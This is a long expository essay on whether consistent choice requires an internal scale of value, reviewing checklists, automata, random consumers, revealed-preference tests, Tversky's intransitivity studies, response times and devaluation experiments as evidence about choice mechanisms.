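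Changing the rule would not entirely remove the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings can always produce a complete and transitive ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the group ranks one option above another if everyone does, that no single person's ranking always decides the result, and that the order of any two options does not depend on how people rank a third. Walasek and Brown treat attributes as voters, and conclude that a person who has only a ranking for each attribute faces the same limits. They note that the problem can disappear if she knows more than how the options rank on each attribute. A common scale would let her use that extra information.

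### How a scale can produce inconsistent choices

Sripada thinks context effects refute only what he calls *axiomatic* theories, in which a utility function summarises consistent preferences. His own theory is *mechanistic*, because it treats value as a quantity in the agent's head that produces preferences. This contrast resembles the one between pattern and process currencies. A preference reversal shows that no fixed utility function fits the agent's choices, but a mechanism that adds up advantages on one scale could still have produced them.

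His example is *multi-attribute decision field theory*, which extends decision field theory to three or more options by giving each option its own running total. At every step, the chooser compares each option with all the others on one attribute and adds the result to that option's total. As in the two-option version, the totals are noisy, and the chooser picks the first option whose total reaches a threshold.

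Suppose candidate A scores 8 for personality and 2 for work ethic, B scores 2 and 8, and S scores 8.2 and 1.8. The table shows how much each candidate's total changes in one step, before noise, if the chooser adds to it that candidate's average advantage over the other two.

| Attribute in focus | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | +2.9 | −6.1 | +3.2 |
| Work ethic | −2.9 | +6.1 | −3.2 |

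If attention stays mostly on work ethic, B moves ahead alone and usually wins. If it stays mostly on personality, A and S move ahead almost together, and which of them wins depends mostly on noise. Over many decisions, B wins about half the time and A and S share the rest, which is the similarity effect. Every step uses a single scale that measures advantages in personality and work ethic in the same units.

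This answers the claim that context effects rule out an internal scale, but it also makes consistent choice weaker evidence for the realist's view. Since a scale and the priority heuristic can each produce both consistent and inconsistent choices, learning that an agent is consistent does little to show which one it uses. Sripada therefore has to rely on more detailed predictions, such as which context effects will occur and how long decisions will take. Positing totals is also a weaker claim than positing stored values, because each candidate's total depends on who else has applied.

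Both explanations of context effects say that the choice depends on which attribute matters to the person at that moment. Walasek and Brown say that the covering value changes, while Sripada says that attention moves. They differ over whether the person adds the advantages together. Suppose a candidate who scores 6 for both personality and work ethic competes with A and B. Someone who goes by a single covering value will never choose her, because she is not the best on either attribute. She will often be chosen if the person adds up advantages, because she gains 1 unit at every step, whichever attribute is in focus, while A and B gain on one attribute and lose more on the other.

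People often choose middling options, which is called the compromise effect, but addition isn't the only way to explain it. Walasek and Brown describe a model in which a person ranks the options separately for each of her goals and gives them points for their ranks. With suitable scoring, the model produces the compromise effect and the other two. But they add that each ranking comes from a utility that varies at random, so even this model assumes an underlying common currency.

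## Whether consistent choice requires a scale

The renter who compared rents first and sizes second chose in a cycle, because she ignored any difference in rent under $50. A small change to her rule would have prevented this. Suppose she first rules out flats that rent for $950 or more, then flats smaller than 50 m², and skips any step that would leave her with no flats. She takes B ($940, 50 m²) over A ($900, 40 m²) for its size, and either of them over C ($980, 60 m²) because C's rent is above the limit. Her choices now fit the ranking B, A, C, although she still never works out what a flat is worth to her.

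### Choosing by checklist

Her new rule is a *checklist*, an ordered list of yes-or-no properties. She discards every option that lacks the first property, unless they all lack it, and then does the same with the next property. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, conclude that using a checklist is "nearly equivalent" to maximising utility, although psychologists and marketing researchers often contrast such procedures with utility maximisation.

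A diner might choose a meal in two steps. He first discards the cold meals if any warm ones are available, then discards the expensive meals if any cheap ones remain. Offered a warm cheap meal, a warm expensive one, a cold cheap one and a cold expensive one, he takes the warm cheap one. If the kitchen runs out of it, he takes the warm expensive one, because he discards both cold meals before he looks at prices. If only the cold meals are left, he takes the cheap one.

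| Meal | Warm? | Cheap? | Score that fits his choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and cheap | yes | yes | 3 |
| Warm and expensive | yes | no | 2 |
| Cold and cheap | no | yes | 1 |
| Cold and expensive | no | no | 0 |

If a man's ranking of meals is complete and transitive, we can assign the meals scores that match it, and he will take the highest-scoring meal on every possible menu even though he never computes a score himself.

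An earlier working paper with the same title, by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), explains why this works for every checklist. Any checklist ranks two options by the first question on which their answers differ, placing the one with the "yes" higher. Dictionaries order words in the same way, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. The option that survives the checklist is always the highest on the menu, because the chooser discards an option only when another surviving option has a "yes" where it has a "no".

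Mandler and colleagues also turn the answers into a utility function. A "yes" to the first property is worth 1/3, a "yes" to the second 1/9, to the third 1/27, and so on. The diner's meals score 4/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Later properties can never outweigh an earlier one, because even an endless series of later "yes" answers is worth less than one earlier "yes" (1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/6, which is less than 1/3).

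For the theorem to apply, each property must be one that an option has or lacks regardless of the other options. Renting for less than $950 is such a property, but being "at least $50 cheaper" is a relation between two flats, and this relation let the renter's original rule produce a cycle. The properties and their order must also stay the same from menu to menu. Mandler and colleagues describe a shopper who first looks for cameras on the top shelf. If two shops stocked the same cameras but put different ones on the top shelf, she might buy a different camera in each shop.

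### Whether every maximiser could use a checklist

Conversely, for any ranking with *n* levels there is a checklist of *k* properties, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ is at least *n*. Each new property can double the number of levels, so 20 properties are enough for a million levels.

This half of the result is less of a threat to realists, because any group of options can count as a "property". For eight meals numbered from 8 (best) to 1 (worst), Mandler and colleagues' method gives the groups {8, 7, 6, 5}, {8, 7, 4, 3} and {8, 6, 4, 2}. If the diner also preferred vegetarian meals when warmth and price were equal, these would be the warm meals, the cheap meals and the vegetarian meals. But if the meals in the second group had nothing in common except their places in the ranking, he would need to know the ranking before he could use the checklist.

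Mandler and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a rule for treating pneumonia. A doctor withholds a certain antibiotic from a child who has had a fever for less than two days, withholds it from a child under three, and otherwise prescribes it. A single property could replace all three steps, but it would be an awkward combination of ages, durations and treatments. They note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use.

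Trade-offs raise the same problem. The diner takes a warm meal whatever it costs, whereas Shizgal and Conover's rats gave up sugar if the competing train of pulses was strong enough. Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who maximises a utility function on finite menus has a checklist that finishes in a finite number of steps, even if she makes trade-offs. But their proof uses properties such as "at least as good as this particular bundle", and it's hard to see how she could check for those without some way of evaluating bundles. The proof shows only that a checklist matching her choices exists, just as the representation theorem shows only that a matching utility function exists.

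The equivalence has limits when there are infinitely many options. No checklist that always finishes would produce the choices of the car buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties, even though she seems like an ideal user of checklists. She would need infinitely many questions about fuel before she could ask one about acceleration.

The diner is still a counterexample to the claim that consistent choice requires a scale, unless the realist can find a scale in the diner's checklist. Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" turns his four meals into 11, 10, 01 and 00, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in binary. A realist could therefore argue that the diner compares numbers one digit at a time. But if there is a warm meal on the menu, he never checks whether the cold ones are cheap, so he doesn't have a complete number for every meal. He also doesn't register how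 much better a warm meal is than a cold one, so he lacks the magnitudes that Sripada's definition of a currency requires.

### Stored rankings and lookup tables

A second diner could make the same choices by memorising the four meals from best to worst and taking the first one available. Mandler and colleagues treat this as the least efficient kind of checklist, since it needs a separate property for every level except the lowest. A third diner could use a *lookup table*, which lists a choice for every menu, as the shopper's twin did. Four meals make 11 menus of two or more meals, so his table has 11 entries.

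The mechanisms differ much more when there are 20 meals, no two of them equally good.

| Mechanism | Stored for 20 meals | Needed to add one more meal |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | as few as 5 properties | nothing, if the properties place it correctly |
| Ranking | 20 places | 1 place, which takes at most 5 comparisons to find |
| Lookup table | 1,048,555 entries | 1,048,575 entries |
| Scale with a stored score for each meal | 20 scores | 1 score |

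A diner who stores a score for each meal he has tried has no score for a new one. If he instead calculated scores by giving 2 points for warmth and 1 for cheapness, he could score a new meal immediately. A diner with a checklist could rank it just as quickly, because both methods use the meal's features, and using features doesn't require a scale.

Another weakness of lookup tables is that few of them are consistent. There are 20,736 ways to fill in a table for four meals, and only 24 fit a ranking without ties, so a table filled in at random has a 1 in 864 chance of being consistent. A consistent table therefore needs a further explanation, such as training, or copying from someone who already had a ranking. Sripada's "How else?" argument about storage is also strong against tables. But neither objection is a reason to prefer a scale to a checklist or a stored ranking, which are compact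 and always produce consistent choices.

### The cost of maximising

Economists often suspect that maximising utility is too demanding for real people. To study how demanding choice rules are, Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models them with an *automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a list of options one at a time. After each option, it either stops and chooses or moves to a state that depends on its current state and the option it just read. Its state is its only memory of earlier options. Salant measures a rule's complexity by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

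*Satisficing* means taking the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. It needs only one state, because the chooser only has to remember that she is still looking. Maximising over *n* possible options without ties needs *n* − 1 states, because the chooser must remember the best option so far. The diner therefore needs three states for his four meals. He starts in the first and stays there while he has seen only the cold, expensive meal. He is in the second when the best meal so far is the cold, cheap one, and in the third when it is the warm, expensive one. The warm, cheap meal needs no state, because he can stop when he comes to it.

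On this measure, maximising is far more demanding than satisficing. Salant mentions an internal American Airlines study from 1981 in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time. He suggests that taking the first satisfactory flight may be simpler for them than finding the best one.

The drawback of the simpler rule is that the agents' choices depend on the order of the flights. Salant proves that any rule whose choices do not depend on order needs at least as many states as maximising. Suppose a machine chooses coffee whenever the list contains both tea and coffee, and is in the same state after reading either one first. If the list is coffee followed by tea, it must choose coffee when it reads tea. But if the list is tea followed by tea, it is in the same state when it reads the second tea, so it would choose coffee, which isn't on the list. The machine therefore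 needs a different state for each first option, except for at most one option that makes it stop immediately.

Salant also proves that a rule that ignores order but fits no ranking needs more states than maximising. For example, someone who always takes the second-best option, as Sen's polite guest did with three apples, has to remember both the best and the second best. Maximising therefore takes more memory than satisficing but less than other rules that ignore order. This suggests one way consistent choice could arise without a scale. An agent might need its choices not to depend on order, and following a ranking would achieve this with the least memory.

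The states of Salant's maximiser record which option is best so far, not how good it is. The machine also needs instructions about which options should replace it, which could come from scores, a stored ranking or a checklist. Salant counts only states, and he acknowledges that choosing makes other demands, such as the effort of finding the next option. The amount of memory needed also depends on the unit used to measure it. A maximiser with a million possible options needs 999,999 states, but 20 on-off switches can represent all of them.

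Salant then works out the best rule for an agent with too few states to maximise. This agent remembers only a few "pivotal" options and otherwise takes the first option above a threshold, which rises as it meets better pivotal options. Adding an option to its list can make it choose worse. Salant derives this rule by maximising expected utility, so an agent can choose inconsistently even when it follows the best rule its memory allows for a fixed scale of value.

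*Complexity and Procedural Choice* describes an experimental test of the automaton approach, in which people repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs. Most used rules that needed fewer states than the best rule, and these simpler rules often earned less. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best rule. This is good evidence that memory had limited them, but it doesn't show what they were comparing when they chose.

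### Random shoppers

The diner at least has a rule that favours some meals over others. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who have no preferences and spend their budgets at random. He found that they would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose, a pattern economists usually explain by assuming that people maximise utility. Becker concluded that economic theory was much more compatible with irrational behaviour than people had suspected.

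*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) gives a short proof that a shopper who divides her budget at random still buys less of a good, on average, as its price rises. Suppose she has income *I* and spends a random share of it on apples, and that this share averages *a*. If apples cost *p* each, she buys *aI/p* of them on average. With $8 and an average share of one half, that is 4 apples at $1 each, 2 at $2 and 1 at $4. Becker assumed that every way of dividing the budget was equally likely, but Peck's proof works for any distribution of shares whose average is strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the distribution stays the same when prices change.

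The averages are exactly what someone would buy if she maximised the utility function *x*ᵃ*y*¹⁻ᵃ, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two goods. Her average purchases therefore have a pattern currency, although she doesn't care what she buys. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) attributes the pattern to the budget, because a fixed amount of money buys fewer onions when onions cost more. It criticises Becker for still assuming that people maximise utility after he had shown that this explanation of demand doesn't need the assumption.

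This criticism is right that falling demand is very weak evidence that anyone has a scale of value. But the random shopper's purchases are orderly only on average. Her individual purchases can contradict one another, and GARP can detect this if the budgets are suitable.

### How hard the test is to pass

In the example where apples and oranges cost $1 and $2 on Monday, and $2 and $1 on Tuesday, suppose a random shopper can buy parts of a fruit and is equally likely to pick any combination that costs exactly $8 each day. She violates GARP only if she buys fewer than 2⅔ of the cheaper fruit on both days. She could buy anything from 0 to 8 of it each day, so the probability of buying fewer than 2⅔ is one third on either day and one ninth on both, which means she passes the test eight times out of nine.

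In 1987 Stephen Bronars used Becker's random choosers to measure the *power* of consistency tests. His method simulates many random choosers facing the same budgets as the real participants and counts how many violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied this method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else at various rates of exchange. In the other, they chose gambles, trading a larger prize against a better chance of winning it. Andreoni and colleagues also made a separate count of only the more serious violations, those with an Afriat index below 0.95.

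| | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers who violated GARP | 75% | 91% |
| Participants who violated GARP | 9% | 44% |
| Random choosers with an index below 0.95 | 59% | 80% |
| Participants with an index below 0.95 | 2% | 14% |

The participants were clearly more consistent than random choosers. More of them violated GARP when choosing gambles, but that test was harder to pass, partly because it included more budgets. Some tests have no power. If prices stay the same and the shopper's budget rises from $8 to $10, nothing she buys with the full $10 was affordable before, so her choices can't violate GARP. Andreoni and colleagues note that tests on yearly household data may be similarly weak because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

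Purely random choice may also be too weak a benchmark. If people mostly choose bundles far from the point where two budgets cross, the test is unlikely to detect their inconsistencies, even if it would detect those of many random choosers. In a variant by Bronars, the random choices centred on the budget shares that participants actually spent. In the experiment on dividing money, this reduced the random choosers' violation rate from 75% to 44%, still far above the participants' 9%.

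Andreoni and colleagues also simulate people by combining choices that different participants made. In one of their examples, two people face the same two budgets and neither violates GARP. There are four ways to combine a choice from the first budget with a choice from the second, and one of them violates GARP. In another example with the same budgets but different choices, no combination does. Bronars's method gives both examples the same power, about 12%, because it ignores what people chose.

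Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the usual burden of proof. They start from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly, and accept that she is approximately maximising utility only if her choices are orderly enough to reject it. A consumer can no longer pass just because the test was weak. But the conclusion is still about the pattern in her choices, and the alternative is still random behaviour. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six experiments that used Becker's random choosers as the alternative to rational choice. They argue that defending the theory by saying that people behave "as if" they maximise utility has harmed the design of such experiments.

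In the experiment on dividing money, a perfect maximiser would always satisfy GARP, whereas a random chooser would satisfy it 25% of the time. A maximiser is therefore four times as likely to satisfy it as a random chooser. For the gambles, random choosers satisfy GARP only 9% of the time, so the ratio is about eleven to one. But someone who reliably follows a stored ranking that puts more above less will also satisfy GARP every time, and so will someone whose checklist produces such a ranking. The test therefore can't distinguish either of them from someone who consults a scale, however many budgets the experimenter adds.

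## How far further behavioural data can identify the mechanism

The kiosk record fits both the shopper and the customer who chooses alphabetically, but only because nobody has yet changed the size of the tea. The choices seen so far underdetermine the mechanism, and a well-chosen new menu would rule out some of the accounts that fit them. But even all possible choices could not distinguish the shopper's mechanism from that of her twin, whose memorised list covers everything the two will ever be offered.

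An observer can deal with the first problem by waiting or by designing better menus. For the second, she needs another kind of evidence or an extra assumption. Behaviour includes more than choices, though. If the shopper hesitates when two drinks are almost equally good, while the twin answers every menu at the same speed, the observer could tell them apart by timing their responses, even though their choices are the same.

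### Three explanations of one choice

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an extreme version of the second problem by asking whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

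Suppose an agent picks A over B. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Pick the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Pick A, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

Adding 1 to both rewards in the second row gives 0 for A and 1 for B, and the agent still picks A. The third planner ignores rewards, so any other numbers would fit just as well. One could even say that the agent wants B and always fails to get it. For the same reason, if the observer may choose any planner, every reward function fits every possible pattern of behaviour.

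Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. They contrast this with two milder problems. The first is that doubling all the rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because it also leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The second is that an observer may have seen the agent in too few environments to work out its rewards. She can solve this by observing it in more environments if it plans perfectly, but not once she allows for imperfect planning.

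### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the three rows of the table, because all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running a planner on its reward function produces the agent's behaviour, so a program for any combination that fits becomes a program for the behaviour with a line or two added. No combination that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. None of the three rows is much more complex than the behaviour either, because a few lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into any of them. For the first row, the added code gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

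Simplicity also can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. If we take a realistic account of the person, reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner favour low rewards over high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic account is more complex than the three in the table, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their other results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single character. They assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, need only short programs.

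Extra assumptions can help an observer choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Many methods assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, with random mistakes, which rules out the planner that seeks the lowest reward. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who relies on this assumption will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

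Their example is a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She might want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob has the weaker hand. Or she might be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. We could find out by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but we would still have to assume that she uses that knowledge to get what she wants.

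These results concern which rewards to ascribe to an agent, so they bear only indirectly on whether it has a process currency. An agent that stores low numbers for good things and picks the lowest has an internal scale, as does one that picks the highest. So for a realist about internal scales, the important contrast is between the first two rows and the third. A planner and a reward function are also only mathematical functions, so even if the observer knew that the first row was correct, the agent might still produce its choices from a table with no rewards in it. But program length is only one consideration. A biologist can also ask which mechanisms a brain could grow, learn and run, and Armstrong and Mindermann's measure includes none of this.

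### Tversky's gamblers

Real people add another complication, because they often choose differently when they face the same options again. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the best-known study of cyclical choice, in which students chose between two gambles at a time from a set of five. The students saw the chance of winning as a black sector on a disc and the prize as a number, which made prizes easier to compare than chances. The last column of the table gives one participant's choices.

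| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | How often the participant chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | 75% of the time over b |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | 85% over c |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | 80% over d |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | 85% over e |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | 85% over a |

Tversky had predicted this cycle from a threshold rule like the one that produced the renter's cycle. Someone following the rule takes the larger prize when the chances of winning differ only a little, and the better chance when they differ a lot. One participant described following almost exactly this rule. When Tversky asked whether it could lead to cycles, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

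Tversky started with 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices in a first session suggested that they might choose in cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from every pair of gambles. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. On this definition, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and he judged the evidence statistically significant in five cases.

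### Rankings that change from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a proper ranking at every moment. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and ranks three meeting places by how near they are. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking is A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Guala's hiring committee has the same cycle, but there the rankings belong to different members instead of different days.

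Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different model, in which a person's ranking can change from one choice to the next but each ranking must be free of cycles. This model still rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose another professor picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the model, he must rank A above B and B above C, and so A above C, at least 80% of the time. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain his choices. In general, the chance of choosing x over y, plus the chance of choosing y over z, minus the chance of choosing x over z, can't exceed 1.

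The participant in the table chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so under the model they should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. They did so only 15% of the time, or in three choices out of 20 instead of at least six. With five gambles there are 20 restrictions of this kind, and the participant's choices broke six of them. But Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that someone whose rankings obeyed the model could easily have produced deviations of this size by chance (p = 0.34). They found only one clear violation among Tversky's eight participants.

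They then repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for a tendency to choose in cycles, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, violated the model significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in simulations it rejected the model for 77% of data sets from choosers who did not fit it.

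Later work has been less favourable to transitive rankings. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in earlier analyses of five of Tversky's participants, a model that rules out majority cycles and one that produces them had both fitted well. The paper analyses Tversky's data and four replications, comparing a version of the threshold rule with a model in which people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. For two thirds of the participants for whom the researchers could make a prediction, the best fit came from one of these two models in a form that predicts majority cycles. The weighing model fitted significantly better than the threshold rule for about 20% of all participants.

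Weighing a chance against a prize seems to require measuring both in the same units, so someone whose choices form a genuine cycle could still be using a common scale to compare differences. A mixture of transitive rankings does not show that a person has a scale. The rankings might change because the weights in a scale vary, or because the person goes through a checklist of questions in a different order each time.

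### A proof that some models cannot be told apart

A mathematical result in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) limits what choice frequencies can reveal about cyclic preferences. The paper compares two families of models. In the first, the strength of preference for an option depends on the other options on the menu, which allows cycles, and the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to that strength. In the second, each option has a fixed value, and the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise its average value minus a penalty. This penalty depends only on the probabilities and might represent a dislike of committing too firmly to one option.

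A case without any cycle shows how the two can agree. Suppose coffee is worth 2 and tea 1. One customer's strength of preference for coffee grows with its lead over tea. It is e²⁻¹, or about 2.7, against 1 for tea, so he takes coffee 2.7 times out of every 3.7, or 73% of the time. A second customer takes coffee with probability *p*. He chooses *p* to maximise his average value, 2*p* + (1 − *p*), minus a penalty of *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is one half. His best *p* is also 73%. The two customers would still match if the values of the drinks changed.

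Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that every model in the first family has an exact match in the second, and vice versa, under two conditions. The choice probabilities must change smoothly as the values change, and they must satisfy a generalised version of the requirement that improving only one option never makes the agent less likely to choose it. The proof takes one menu at a time, so the cost may follow a different formula on each menu. Requiring a single formula for all menus might still make it possible to tell some of the models apart. Without that requirement, Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using evidence such as decision times or brain activity, but they warn that this takes further assumptions about how the evidence relates to choice.

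### How long a choice takes

Someone will choose A over B whether she values A twice as much as B or ten times as much. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* points out that response times can help distinguish these cases, because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference.

Speed can even show which of two options someone prefers when her choices are noisy. Suppose a shopper takes coffee on six days and tea on four. These counts don't settle which she likes better on average, because her liking may vary from day to day. If coffee was ahead by 1 unit on each of the six days and tea was ahead by 4 on each of the others, tea was ahead by 1 unit on average. Her tea choices, which reflect the larger differences, should then have been quicker. But if she made at least as many coffee choices as tea choices within every time limit, tea can't have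 been ahead on average. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) derive a general condition on response times that reveals a preference without any assumption about the distribution of the noise.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) extended the method to cycles and applied it to two existing sets of choices between lotteries. Among the cycles for which the method revealed a preference at every step, the preferences were themselves cyclic in 19% of cases in one set and 14% in the other. According to the researchers, no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can explain these cases, even if the preferences change from one choice to the next. In the most common cycles, people made a series of small concessions. For instance, they repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then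 accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the lottery they started with.

This method separates a noisy chooser with transitive preferences from one with cyclic preferences. Response times could also separate the shopper from her twin, if finding an entry in a memorised list takes equally long for every menu. But they don't separate some other pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their condition holds both for standard random utility models, in which a person compares noisy values, and for drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't show which process took place.

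Speed can also mislead researchers who interpret it without a model. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* reports that selfish and generous choices took equally long once the analysis accounted for how strongly people preferred one option to the other. Some had taken earlier differences in speed as evidence that sharing money is intuitive while selfish choices take deliberation. Those differences could instead have come from a single process that is slower when the options are close in value.

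How quickly animals respond to a single option provides further evidence. In *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, rats chose between an option that gave them information and one that didn't. On some trials only one lever was available, and the rats pressed it faster if it belonged to the option they usually chose when they had both. A rat that stored only the winner of each pair would have no stored result to use when a single lever appeared, so this finding favours a separate strength for each option. It doesn't show whether that strength measures value or habit. The rats' speed in pressing for the uninformative option also varied a great deal between versions of the experiment, although that option never changed, so its strength seems to depend on the alternative.

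### What a chooser looks at

Researchers can record which facts a person looks at by following her eyes with a camera, or by hiding each fact on a screen until she clicks on it. Suppose the renter is comparing three flats and uncovers all the rents, then the sizes of the two cheapest flats. She never looks at the size of the third, so she can't have rejected it based on a total that included its actual size. Her search pattern therefore distinguishes a checklist from a procedure that adds up every attribute of every flat.

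A record of what people look at can't distinguish between two procedures that need the same information in the same order. Someone choosing a flat might look at all the rents and then all the sizes, whether she is counting how many attributes favour each flat or adding up the advantages on a common scale, as in decision field theory. The people in the studies Hayden and Niv cite, who compared options one attribute at a time, could have been doing either. Looking at a fact also doesn't prove that a person used it. A researcher can check by changing the fact and offering the choice again, but that check relies on evidence from choices.

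Verbal reports have similar limits. The student who described the threshold rule to Tversky gave a good description of his own choices. But the participants told Tversky they were almost certain their preferences were transitive, so they did not know everything about how they chose.

### Combinations that nobody has offered before

Shizgal and Conover's package experiment left open whether the rats combined two values or learned the package's rank from experience. An agent's first choices between new combinations of familiar things are more informative.

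Suppose a customer prefers coffee with a biscuit to tea with cake, and tea with fruit to juice with a biscuit. If he adds up the value of a drink and a snack, he must also prefer coffee with fruit to juice with cake. This follows from adding the first two preferences as inequalities, since tea and the biscuit appear on both sides and cancel. If he has never met the last two combinations, he can't choose between them from a memorised ranking of the earlier ones. If he makes the predicted choice straight away, and keeps doing so in other cases of this kind, he is probably basing his choices on the separate drinks and snacks.

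However, a customer with a checklist would also pass. If he always chooses by the drink and looks at the snack only to break ties, his first two choices show that he ranks coffee above tea and tea above juice, so he takes coffee with fruit. To tell the two kinds of customer apart, the experimenter has to improve the snack that comes with the juice until it outweighs the difference between the drinks, at which point only the customer who adds will switch.

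Switching would rule out that checklist, but the customer might still lack a scale of value. Training could have given him one tendency to reach for coffee and another to reach for cake, and the two might add up to a stronger or weaker pull towards each tray. He would then choose the tray he felt the strongest pull towards, without judging how good anything on it is.

### When a reward loses its value

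In a devaluation experiment, a researcher makes one reward less attractive and checks whether the agent's choices change before it can learn from new results. Suppose a rat has learned to press a left lever for sugar water and a right one for food pellets, and prefers the left. Away from the levers, the researcher gives the rat sugar water followed by a drug that makes it ill. She then returns the rat to both levers with the rewards switched off, so that pressing teaches it nothing about the new value of sugar water.

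The test separates two mechanisms. A rat that works out what each lever leads to and how good that outcome is now should switch to the right-hand lever, while a rat that has only a tendency to press left, as a policy-gradient learner would, should keep pressing left. Shizgal and Conover's experiment with salt-depleted rats was less suited to separating them, because those rats received salt water whenever they chose it and could have adjusted their behaviour as they went along.

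A rat that keeps pressing left might still have an internal scale. Temporal difference learning could have left it with a stored prediction, not yet corrected, that the left lever is worth 10 units. At first it would behave like a rat with no stored values. A switch to the right lever doesn't prove that the rat uses magnitudes either, since it might simply rank foods and have moved sugar to the bottom after the illness. A better test would be to make the sugar slightly less attractive and then offer it against several other foods, because a ranking alone doesn't determine how far down the sugar should move.

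Devaluation comes closer than other behavioural tests to the imaginary surgery on the shopper and her twin. If coffee made both sisters ill, the shopper would need to change only one score, while the twin would have to revise several entries unless her list already included instructions for what to do after coffee had made her ill. This test too would fail to distinguish the sisters if the twin's list covered every such event, though it's hard to imagine how anyone could have acquired such a list.

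### Lower faculties and simpler explanations

When two mechanisms fit all the behaviour, people often appeal to a principle to decide between them. Morgan's canon favours the mechanism that involves the lower mental faculty, and explanatory parsimony favours the explanation that assumes less. These principles can conflict. A lookup table looks like the lower mechanism because it needs no ability to evaluate anything, so Morgan's canon might favour it over a scale. But with many options the table has to store far more than a scale does, so parsimony would favour the scale.

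The canon also requires an agreed order of faculties, and a scale's place in that order isn't obvious. Registering that one food is better than another by a certain amount may be a fairly basic ability, while remembering a separate answer for every possible menu might demand much more of a brain. The canon is useful in cases like the sea slug's, but it is little help when a scale and a checklist fit the data equally well.

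Which model is most parsimonious depends on how we measure parsimony. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that parsimony favours transitive preferences, because their model fits most of the data while permitting only a narrow range of choice frequencies. That is a good reason to take the model seriously. But for five gambles it allows any mixture of 120 rankings, whereas Tversky's threshold rule, in its basic form, needs only an order of importance and one threshold. The mixture model is simpler in that it rules out more possible data, but the threshold rule has a shorter description. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a further reason for caution, since on their measure an explanation that mentions no rewards is among the simplest for any agent.

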